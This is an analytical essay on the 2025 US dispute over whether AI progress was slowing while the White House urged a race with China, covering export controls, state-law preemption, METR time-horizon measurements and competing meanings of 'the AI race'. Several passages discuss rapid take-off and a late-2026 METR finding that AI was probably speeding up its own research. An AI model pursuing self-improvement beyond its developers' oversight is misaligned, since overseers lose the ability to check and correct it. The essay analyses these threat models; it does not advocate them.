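# Slow AI progress and an urgent race with China: can both claims be held at once?

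## The events and terms behind the dispute

During 2025, officials in Donald Trump's White House and technology investors close to them made two claims about artificial intelligence. The first was that AI was improving gradually, with no sudden leap to superhuman machines under way, so legal duties inspired by fear of such a leap were a mistake. The second was that the United States was in a race with China, and that winning it required huge data centres, a strategy for exporting American chips and software, and fewer legal limits on AI companies. Critics replied that a technology cannot be both too ordinary to regulate and important enough to mobilise a country for. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what the two sides meant by their terms.

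### Models, chips and take-off

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it can be unremarkable a year later. Building one takes enormous computing power, or "compute". Many thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months in data centres that need large supplies of electricity. Running the finished model for users takes additional compute. Much of the policy in this dispute concerns these physical resources, because governments have more influence over chips, land and power lines than over research ideas.

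American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best chips, which gives Washington leverage through export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and the tools for making them abroad. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, limits on sales to China were already in force, and rules restricting exports to more than 100 countries were pending. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), the wider rules were meant to stop China from getting chips through places such as the Persian Gulf and Southeast Asia. Despite the controls, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months, according to a Financial Times finding cited in Sharon Goldman's Fortune article *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (2025).

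People in the field define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in different ways. Loosely, it means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some speakers mean something stricter, so "AGI is not near" can be true on one definition and false on another.

A rapid take-off is a scenario in which, around the arrival of AGI, AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improved version does the research faster, and progress speeds up so quickly that one system or developer pulls far ahead of all others. David Sacks, the White House adviser at the centre of the dispute, described it as a story in which the leading model would "use its intelligence to self-improve, leaving others in the dust". *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces his text in full.

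If a take-off is likely, there may be little time to test or correct a dangerous system, which is a strong reason to have rules in place beforehand. Second place in a race would also be worth very little. Dismissing the take-off scenario therefore weakens both a leading argument for safety rules and a leading argument for hurrying. Much of the dispute is over whether there is another good reason to hurry.

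### The rules under debate

"Safety rules" here means legal duties on the developers of frontier models. A law might require a developer to test a model before release, for instance to learn whether it would help an amateur build a biological weapon. It might also require the developer to publish a safety plan, share test results with the government, or report serious incidents to an authority.

At the start of 2025 the federal government had one rule of this kind, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies share safety test results and other information about AI systems above a certain threshold. The exchanges were confidential, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the public knew little about how they had worked.

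The other proposals came from the states. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to reduce extreme risks from AI by regulating developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, described narrower bills that three states were then considering. These were aimed at the risk that the most advanced models would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. The bills mostly required transparency from large developers and protected whistleblowers, without creating new liability for harm. New York's went further and would have barred the release of models that posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents.

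It was also a small part of state AI law. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a New York University count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Only Colorado had put broad duties on developers, and its law addressed discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and the like.

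Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote an unusually sweeping form of it into Trump's tax and spending bill. In the wording that Hung (2026) reproduces, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempted with a federal rule, as Fu and Phillips-Robins show with cases from aviation to food labelling, but the ten-year moratorium included no replacement.

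The moratorium's wording also covered both laws on fake sexual images and bills on frontier models. How fast frontier models are improving has almost no bearing on whether a state should punish someone for making such images, so a moratorium this broad needed a different justification. Its supporters argued that a patchwork of state and local laws was holding back American firms in their competition with China.

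### The officials and their allies

Sacks, whom the press called the "AI czar", was Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto. His venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, had invested in Airbnb, Reddit and the defence company Anduril. He also co-hosted *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors, and in 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his house in San Francisco. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, had been an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, a well-known Silicon Valley venture firm. Michael Kratsios directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Vice President JD Vance, also a former venture capitalist, told an audience of technology executives in July, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders." Most of these details come from *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025),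 a report on the event where Vance spoke.

Goldman calls Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios "accelerationists", people who want AI developed and deployed as fast as possible and who expect caution and regulation to do more harm than good. She traces the outlook to a 2023 blog post by Marc Andreessen, the investor behind Andreessen Horowitz and a member of Meta's board. In 2024, Andreessen complained that America was about to "hamstring" itself with onerous regulation while China pressed ahead. He was combining opposition to regulation with a warning about China, the combination at issue in this dispute, well before the administration took office.

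The companies had their own reasons to agree. Microsoft and Meta treated the state-law moratorium as a top priority, and Kratsios and Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of its rival AMD appeared at the launch of the administration's AI plan. But some of the companies' interests differed. Chipmakers gain from selling abroad, which export controls limit, while model developers may welcome a chip shortage among foreign rivals.

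### January to August 2025

On 20 January, within hours of taking office, Trump revoked Biden's order. The same day, DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1, a model built for complex problem-solving. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, R1 ranked among the ten best models in the world, and DeepSeek had made it with fewer and weaker chips and at much lower cost than American models required.

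On 21 January Trump promoted Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that planned to invest up to $500 billion in data centres and the electricity to run them. Two days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

Alarm about R1 spread over the following weekend. On 26 January, Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that Fortune (2025) reprinted, referring to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race in 1957. On Monday 27 January, American stocks lost more than $1 trillion, and Trump called DeepSeek's rise a wake-up call for American industry.

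Sacks drew two lessons. The first was that the race would be close. In the interview reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he said R1 was "basically comparable" to o1, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier, and he put the American lead at three to six months. "Lead" here means the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

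His second lesson was that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, because it had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Fortune (2025) disputed the claim about China. The claim about American companies was also weak, since most of the order had consisted of studies and reports that federal agencies had already finished, and the key provision still in effect was the duty to share information about the most powerful models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale and welcomed the new administration, called the order too long but declined to name anything harmful in it. R1 showed that a Chinese firm could come close to the frontier, but not that disclosure rules were the reason.

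The House passed the tax and spending bill, including the ten-year moratorium, on 22 May. Senators first tied the moratorium to federal money, so that states wanting broadband or AI infrastructure subsidies would have to give up regulating AI. A late compromise would have cut the term to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and performers. It collapsed when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, backed out and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

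The Senate adopted the amendment before dawn on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Opponents had included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement focused on Cantwell's campaign against the measure. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, that the argument on the floor and in letters to Congress was largely about children, musicians, and states' right to protect their residents, so the vote was not a verdict on how fast AI was moving.

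On 23 July the administration published *Winning the Race*, the plan that Trump had ordered in January. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed it. The launch was a live podcast, with Sacks and his *All-In* co-hosts among the presenters, held in the Washington auditorium where Franklin Roosevelt had announced military conscription in 1940. Sacks said as it opened that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable."

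The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". What kind of race this is, and what would count as winning, are less clear than that sentence suggests. The plan expects AI to bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, all at the same time.

The plan has more than 90 recommendations under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It calls for quicker permits for data centres and a larger electricity grid. It also calls for exporting American chips, models and applications to allies and for tighter enforcement of the controls on chip exports to adversaries. Trump signed three orders that day, one on exporting American AI technology, one on permits for data centres, and one against what he called "woke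 AI" in government.

*America's AI Action Plan* says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It treats AI's importance as a reason to leave the industry alone, whereas the critics treat it as a reason for rules. The plan asks federal agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit the funding where those laws might make it less effective, though it adds that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Vivek Chilukuri, one of several experts who annotated the plan in *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the Washington national security think tank CNAS, saw this as an attempt to get much of the moratorium's effect by other means. An executive order on state laws followed in December.

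The plan does address risk, however. It includes sections on research into controlling AI systems and making them more reliable, on evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and on biosecurity, and its introduction calls for "constant vigilance" against misuse, theft and unforeseen dangers. It treats frontier models as something that could be dangerous enough for the government to study, but does much less to put legal duties on the companies making them.

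On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, its long-awaited flagship model. Two days later, Sacks argued on X that the predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong and that several companies' models were clustering at a similar level. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, his main point was that a single model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. The economist Tyler Cowen reposted the text on Marginal Revolution and agreed with Sacks, saying that he liked GPT-5 but that it did not support the extreme scenarios.

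Sacks put his name to both the plan and the post, which came out seventeen days apart. The dispute is over whether AI can be advancing too gradually to need rules and still be urgent enough to mobilise for.

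## What was claimed about the pace of AI progress

In the summer of 2025, people who said that AI progress was slow could mean any of three things:

- Gains have shrunk: each new frontier model improves on earlier ones by less than models used to.
- No rapid take-off is under way, and no developer is pulling away from the others.
- AGI is not near: it is many years off.

Each of the three claims can be true while another is false. People may have moved so easily from one to another because all three sound reassuring.

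If five companies' models all doubled in ability every seven months and the companies took turns in the lead, no take-off would be under way, but gains would not have shrunk either.

Someone can also deny that a take-off has begun and still expect AGI soon. At the end of August 2025, when several AI companies were level with one another, Jack Clark of Anthropic thought things were "pretty well on track" for a very powerful system that could be built by the end of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted Clark in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), but thought that date much too early.

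Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the post, agreed that rapid progress was "indisputable" but was surer than ever that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would not scale up to AGI. Ruthenis thought they might even automate AI research and set off runaway improvement without ever counting as AGI.

Gains can also shrink while AGI gets close. In the August post *GPT-5*, Mowshowitz quoted a commentator who thought each jump since GPT-2 had been smaller than the last but more useful. The commentator saw rare cases and reliability as the remaining obstacles, and thought a small improvement there could make a model usable for many new jobs. If that is right, small improvements could be enough to reach AGI.

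### Sacks's post of 9 August

Sacks spent most of his post, as Marginal Revolution reproduces it, arguing that no take-off was under way. He wrote that the leading models had similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and that the companies kept overtaking one another, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He also wrote that the models were specialising in different things, such as coding or mathematics, whereas the "doomers" had expected one model to become all-knowing.

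These were fair observations, and they are evidence against a take-off that had already started. They are much weaker evidence about whether one was coming, because until AI became good at AI research, we would expect several companies to be bunched together whether or not a take-off lay ahead. Companies that use similar methods could also speed up together, in which case the gaps between them would not show how fast they were moving.

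Sacks allowed that the situation "could change", but the change he described was commercial. He said the market might shrink to a few firms once the investment boom ended.

He wrote that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives, and that people had to give them context, prompt them heavily and check their output. He concluded that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". He did not define AGI or say when he expected it, and his calling it overhyped does not rule out its arrival within five years.

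He denied that gains had shrunk and did not claim that AI had stalled. "None of this is to gainsay the progress," he wrote, before praising "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" at the top companies.

Sacks also wrote twice that competition "helps America win the AI race", first when discussing five American companies at the frontier and again in his summary. He did not name the five. Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025), listed eight candidates. Sacks mentioned China once, saying it had "gone all-in on open source", meaning models that anyone may download and adapt.

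Both claims appear in one post of about 600 words. The post makes no argument about safety rules; the closest Sacks came was a worry that "Trust & Safety" work could turn into government censorship. He did not connect his view of the pace of AI progress to his view of the law.

Cowen's endorsement concerned the same subject as Sacks's post. He rejected both utopian and destructive extreme scenarios, and he called the replies to Sacks "rather unconvincing". He liked GPT-5, so he almost certainly did not mean that progress had stopped.

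### Krishnan and "imminent AGI"

In the weeks after GPT-5's release, Krishnan made a stronger claim, writing on X that "this notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful" and was "now effectively proven wrong". He promised to explain separately, but when Zvi quoted the remark on 9 September, the only reason Krishnan had given was GPT-5.

Krishnan did not define "imminent" or "AGI", and his claim depends heavily on what both terms mean. Mowshowitz thought the remark reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but wrong if it meant years rather than decades. The Financial Times was then defining AGI as AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, a stricter test than matching people at most intellectual work. Lisa Su of AMD said that she believed in AGI but not that AI would be smarter than people. Goldman (2025) reports in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's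 latest vibe shift* that Altman spoke in January as if AGI were imminent and by August was calling the term unhelpful.

It is hard to see how GPT-5 could have proved the point on any definition. A commentator called Prinz, quoted in the same September post, noted that OpenAI had chosen to give the name to a cheap, fast model. It could have given it to o3 four months earlier, or waited four months and given it to a reasoning model that had just won gold at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. The choice of which model to call GPT-5 does not affect when AGI arrives. A modest release might reasonably lower someone's estimate of the chance of AGI within a year or two, but "proven wrong" is a much stronger claim.

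The chance that AGI arrives very early matters more for policy than the best single guess of when it will arrive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quoted, thought it made little difference whether one's middle estimate was six years or fifteen, but that strategy should change substantially if the chance of AI fully automating AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. To justify ignoring AGI, Krishnan would have had to show that the chance of an early arrival was negligible.

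Jason Calacanis, Sacks's co-host on *All-In*, was less sceptical. He predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with machines before 2030. Mowshowitz remarked that this could hardly happen unless AGI came soon.

### How Washington heard GPT-5

In mid-August, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that suspicions of a slowdown were starting to influence American trade and technology policy. Many of Biden's staff had believed that AI's steep growth could become dangerous by the end of the decade. Analysts told the paper that, "with AGI no longer considered a risk", Washington had now turned to making sure that American chips and models dominated the world.

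Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, attributed the change to "a different belief in the likelihood of a hard AGI take-off scenario", where "hard" means rapid. The article's headline is about shrinking gains, the analysts discussed AGI, and McBride discussed take-off. A hurried reader could easily mistake these for a single claim that AI had stopped getting better.

Mowshowitz called the reaction to GPT-5 a "reverse DeepSeek moment". He argued that people had overrated R1 in January because of a misleading story about its cost and an attractive free app, and that similar accidents hurt OpenAI in August. GPT-5 was several models under one name, and the software that chose which one answered a question was broken at launch. Users also hit tight limits and missed the personality of an older model, GPT-4o. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up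 some things", according to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*.

The name GPT-5 also made progress look slower than it was. Only one minor release had come between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so users saw the whole improvement at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and its rivals released strong models too. GPT-5 was a small improvement on o3, and people who thought of GPT-4 as the previous model tended to assume that this was all that two years of work had produced.

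Mowshowitz's evidence about Washington came mainly from Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy. Kasten said that "tons of people who barely use AI" had been asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure, though he did not think it was one. He gave the example of someone whose employer forbade one model and who used another at home only because it was the first they had tried. People in that position have little besides headlines to judge a new model by.

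This evidence is weak. Kasten called his illustration stylised, and Mowshowitz was campaigning against chip sales to China and thought AGI was probable. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, predicted that policymakers would pick up the slowdown story but did not report that they had. Krishnan's remark and the Financial Times article are better evidence that the mood had changed.

It is more doubtful that GPT-5 changed any policy. Mowshowitz pointed out that, well before the launch, Sacks had been talking about market share and the administration had agreed a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates. The timing of the White House's action plan supports him, since it was published, with its programme for exporting American AI, fifteen days before GPT-5 came out. The disappointing launch seems instead to have given officials a new argument for something they already believed.

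### Whether gains had shrunk

The serious case for a slowdown concerned pretraining, the stage of building a model in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, traced the breakthroughs of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to better pretraining, and asked whether current AI was about as good as it would be for a while. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, told the Financial Times that "pure" language models trained on text were reaching diminishing returns. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton tested leading models on scientific research, web tasks, coding and customer service, and found that GPT-5 was cheap and quick but consistently performed in the middle of the field.

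But GPT-5 may not have been a test of that theory. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each used roughly a hundred times more pretraining compute, but the step to GPT-5 did not. Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model but was short of chips, and chose to make one that was cheap to run. The Financial Times cited estimates that GPT-5 trained on hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, compared with several thousand for GPT-4. The two accounts need not conflict, because the amount of pretraining compute can't be worked out from the number of chips alone. If Transformer was right, GPT-5 was weak evidence about what a much larger model could do.

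Companies had also found that they could improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This had produced large gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result. Returns from pretraining could therefore fall while models went on improving just as fast. Ordinary users might not notice the improvement, because a chatbot that already answers simple questions well has little room to do better. That is how Mowshowitz understood Altman's remark to reporters that chatbots were "not going to get much better" although the underlying models were improving rapidly. He also thought that Kapoor's verdict applied to the version of GPT-5 meant for everyday users, not the stronger ones.

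Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, judged the jump from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 to be bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He said that people who alleged a slowdown because of GPT-5 were "fooling themselves". Ball had worked for the same administration as Sacks and Krishnan, and his view is informed, but it is an opinion rather than a measurement. His comparison also stops at o3, which came out four months before GPT-5, the release that caused the argument.

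METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a measure that covered those months. Its method is set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The researchers collected more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Then they ran each AI model six times on every task. For each model they fitted a curve relating its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

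log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log(t)

The numbers a and b come from the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is e^(a/b). The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, in human working time. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours.

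*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a comment on the forum LessWrong, compared GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. For an 80% chance of success, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, against a previous best of 20 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

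METR had estimated that the horizon doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, over the long run, and METR (2026) later confirmed this figure with a larger set of tasks. METR published o3's result on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5's on 6 August, 112 days later. The horizon rose from 92 to 137 minutes between the two, which works out at a doubling every 195 days. Both estimates are uncertain, so the closeness of the match is luck. Still, the most disappointing release of the year was in line with the long-run trend. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend".

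The same figures support Sacks on take-off, since models from two companies had horizons within half an hour of each other. They also support Cowen's doubts about the extreme scenarios. A reply to tdo noted that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, implied an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's. In August 2025, then, it was reasonable to say that progress was slower than the most dramatic forecasts, but wrong, on this measure, to say that it had slowed down.

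The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are tidier than most real work. In 2025, METR found that AI agents often wrote code that functioned but was not ready to use because it was poorly tested or of poor quality. This is a good reason to think the horizons overstate what a model can do in an office, but it does not show that they overstate how fast models improve, unless the gap between tests and real work is widening.

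In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of between two and thirty minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5 was already past that easier range. On Fithian's account, a steady doubling time beyond it represents more progress than the same doubling time did earlier, which makes a slowdown in 2025 look even less likely.

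### What happened next

OpenAI's next model on METR's list, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025, which METR called "on-trend". Horizons then rose sharply. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, managed about five. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours within weeks, and that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The range around the twelve-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set contained few tasks long enough to test such a model.

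By May METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models could do was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

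If a working week is forty hours, the horizon had grown more than seventeenfold since GPT-5. At the old pace of one doubling every 196 days, it would have reached only about twelve hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the uncertainty in human completion times was handled, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

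Progress was much less impressive on work that a computer cannot grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff work with AI to argue that the famous charts of AI progress mislead. An extrapolation of METR's trend from other benchmarks gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Naam put that at 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work, which would make that estimate about twelve minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. This is a better argument for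 caution than anything GPT-5 provided, and it concerns how far test results carry over to real work. Naam still calls the models' abilities impressive.

The claim that no take-off is under way has become harder to defend. In November 2026 METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration probably came from AI's own contribution to the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible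 reading.

A doubled pace is still far from a "godlike superintelligence", and an assessment of one company cannot show whether it is leaving the others behind. But by then AI was probably speeding up its own development, as Sacks's "doomers" had predicted.

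## What people mean by a race with China

The White House's action plan likened the contest with China to the space race, which the United States won by landing people on the Moon first. People use "the AI race" to mean at least four contests, most of which have no such endpoint. They differ in what the winner would gain and in whether slow AI progress would remove the reason to hurry.

| Contest | What winning would be | Who describes it that way | Does the urgency depend on rapid AI progress? |
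|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold race | Reaching AGI, or something nearly as powerful, first and gaining a lasting advantage from it | Many of President Biden's officials; some heads of AI companies | Yes, almost entirely |
| Market-share race | Most of the world running on American chips, models and applications | Sacks and Krishnan | Not much, if customers find it hard to switch later |
| Adoption race | Putting AI to use more widely at home than the rival does | Analysts of Chinese policy | Very little; today's models would do |
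| Military race | Having the better AI-equipped forces at any given time | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon | Partly; an old model is a bigger handicap when new ones are much better |

Speakers rarely say which of these they have in mind, and some switch between them in a single speech.

### Being first to AGI

The most exact account of the threshold race comes from two of its opponents, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. On their definition, a country races to AGI if the wish to get there before others is the main thing behind its decisions about frontier AI. Their AGI is a demanding kind, at least as good as the most competent people at every sort of intellectual work. People who favour racing, they write, usually make four assumptions:

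- AGI is possible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not will have a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world.
- The security of other countries depends on who gets that advantage.
- At least one rival is racing already, or is likely to start.

If all four hold, racing looks like the only sensible choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with a table of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does, 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if it races. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

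The conclusion depends heavily on the 0, the payoff to a country that lets its rival reach AGI alone. The payoff is that low only if the winner can keep its lead and use it. If the slower country could catch up within a year or two, so that its payoff was 2.5, holding back would be the better response to a rival that raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that "there is no GDP race" because a race needs a clear goal, and for the same reason they do not count a contest that offers no decisive advantage as an AGI race.

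Whether a winner could keep its lead depends on how fast AI improves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which a rapid take-off makes even a small gap impossible to close. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought "a lead of mere months could be decisive", but only if the take-off was rapid.

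He needed that condition because a small lead stays small without something like a rapid take-off. If one country is three months ahead and the length of the tasks models can do doubles every seven months, roughly METR's long-run estimate, its models can handle tasks about 35% longer than its rival's can. If the length doubles every month, they can handle tasks eight times as long.

Many of Biden's officials seem to have believed in the threshold. Yi-Ling Liu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, in Transformer, describes three ideas that became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT's release in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. In Axios' *A chilling, "catastrophic" warning* (2025), published two days before Biden left office, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned that the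 next few years would determine whether China or America prevailed. Axios' reporters added that Biden's senior officials privately described every move as an attempt to stop China getting there first.

This is good evidence that the officials cared about beating China, but weaker evidence that AGI was the reason. The private remarks, as Axios paraphrased them, were about AI in general. The administration's first big export controls on chips came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so fears that spread after its release cannot explain them, though some of the people who designed the controls were already worried about advanced AI. The Axios reporters expected no single winner, because they thought other countries would soon match any breakthrough by research, hacking or spying. Sullivan later allowed for this possibility too. He set out eight scenarios in Foreign Affairs, and Walter Isaacson,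 interviewing him for PBS in 2026, picked out one in which the country that fell behind could catch up fairly easily.

The idea of a single decisive victory survived the change of president, at least as a slogan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may have meant only that AI was important, but the slogan fits a threshold race better than it fits the contest his advisers were describing.

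### Selling the American stack

Krishnan gave the clearest statement of the alternative at a conference in September 2025. According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he said the race was about getting most of the world to use the American AI stack, meaning chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said. He suggested that it might be measured by counting tokens, the units of text that models process, though nobody has a good way of doing this for Chinese systems. Axios called the idea aspirational.

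Sacks had already put a number on winning in a speech on 10 June 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race*, he said that America would have won if, in five years, its technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute". CIO Dive quotes him describing defeat as the Chinese technology company Huawei being "everywhere" with 80% of the market. He did not say what an even split would count as, although that result is possible.

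Counting compute and counting tokens can also give opposite answers. If an Indonesian bank runs an open-source Chinese model on Nvidia chips, a count of compute favors America, and a count of tokens by model favors China. Sacks would probably have been content with the first count, since he argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Dominance over the whole stack is a more ambitious aim, since a country could dominate in chips while losing in models.

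The market-share race does not require AGI, but it depends on lock-in, meaning that customers who have built on one supplier's products are slow to switch to another. Without lock-in, America could win back next year whatever market share it lost this year.

The idea predates the administration. Shortly before leaving office, Sullivan recalled Marc Andreessen telling him that a national security adviser should care whether the world's AI applications ran "on American rails". Sullivan thought this was "a very fair point".

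But Sacks also gave military reasons for winning the race. In the June speech he said that losing would hurt the armed forces and "alter the balance of power in the world". A week or so earlier he had told listeners to *All-In* that the armies of the future would be made up of AI-powered drones and robots, according to Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025). A large share of the world's chip sales does not bring military power by itself. It might help indirectly, by paying for research or by giving Washington leverage over countries that depend on American suppliers, but this needs a separate argument.

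### Using AI widely, and fighting with it

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, has said that "China is running a different kind of race". *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes the remark and explains that the race is about diffusion, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding defines as the widespread adoption of new technologies. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan said that America would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and AGI. If he is right that China is competing on something else, the United States could be ahead in compute and AGI while China is ahead in diffusion.

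Adoption hardly depends on rapid progress at the frontier. If models stopped improving tomorrow, a country that used the existing ones in its factories and hospitals would still gain an advantage over a country that did not. A slowdown would make adoption more important, because countries would have fewer new inventions to compete over.

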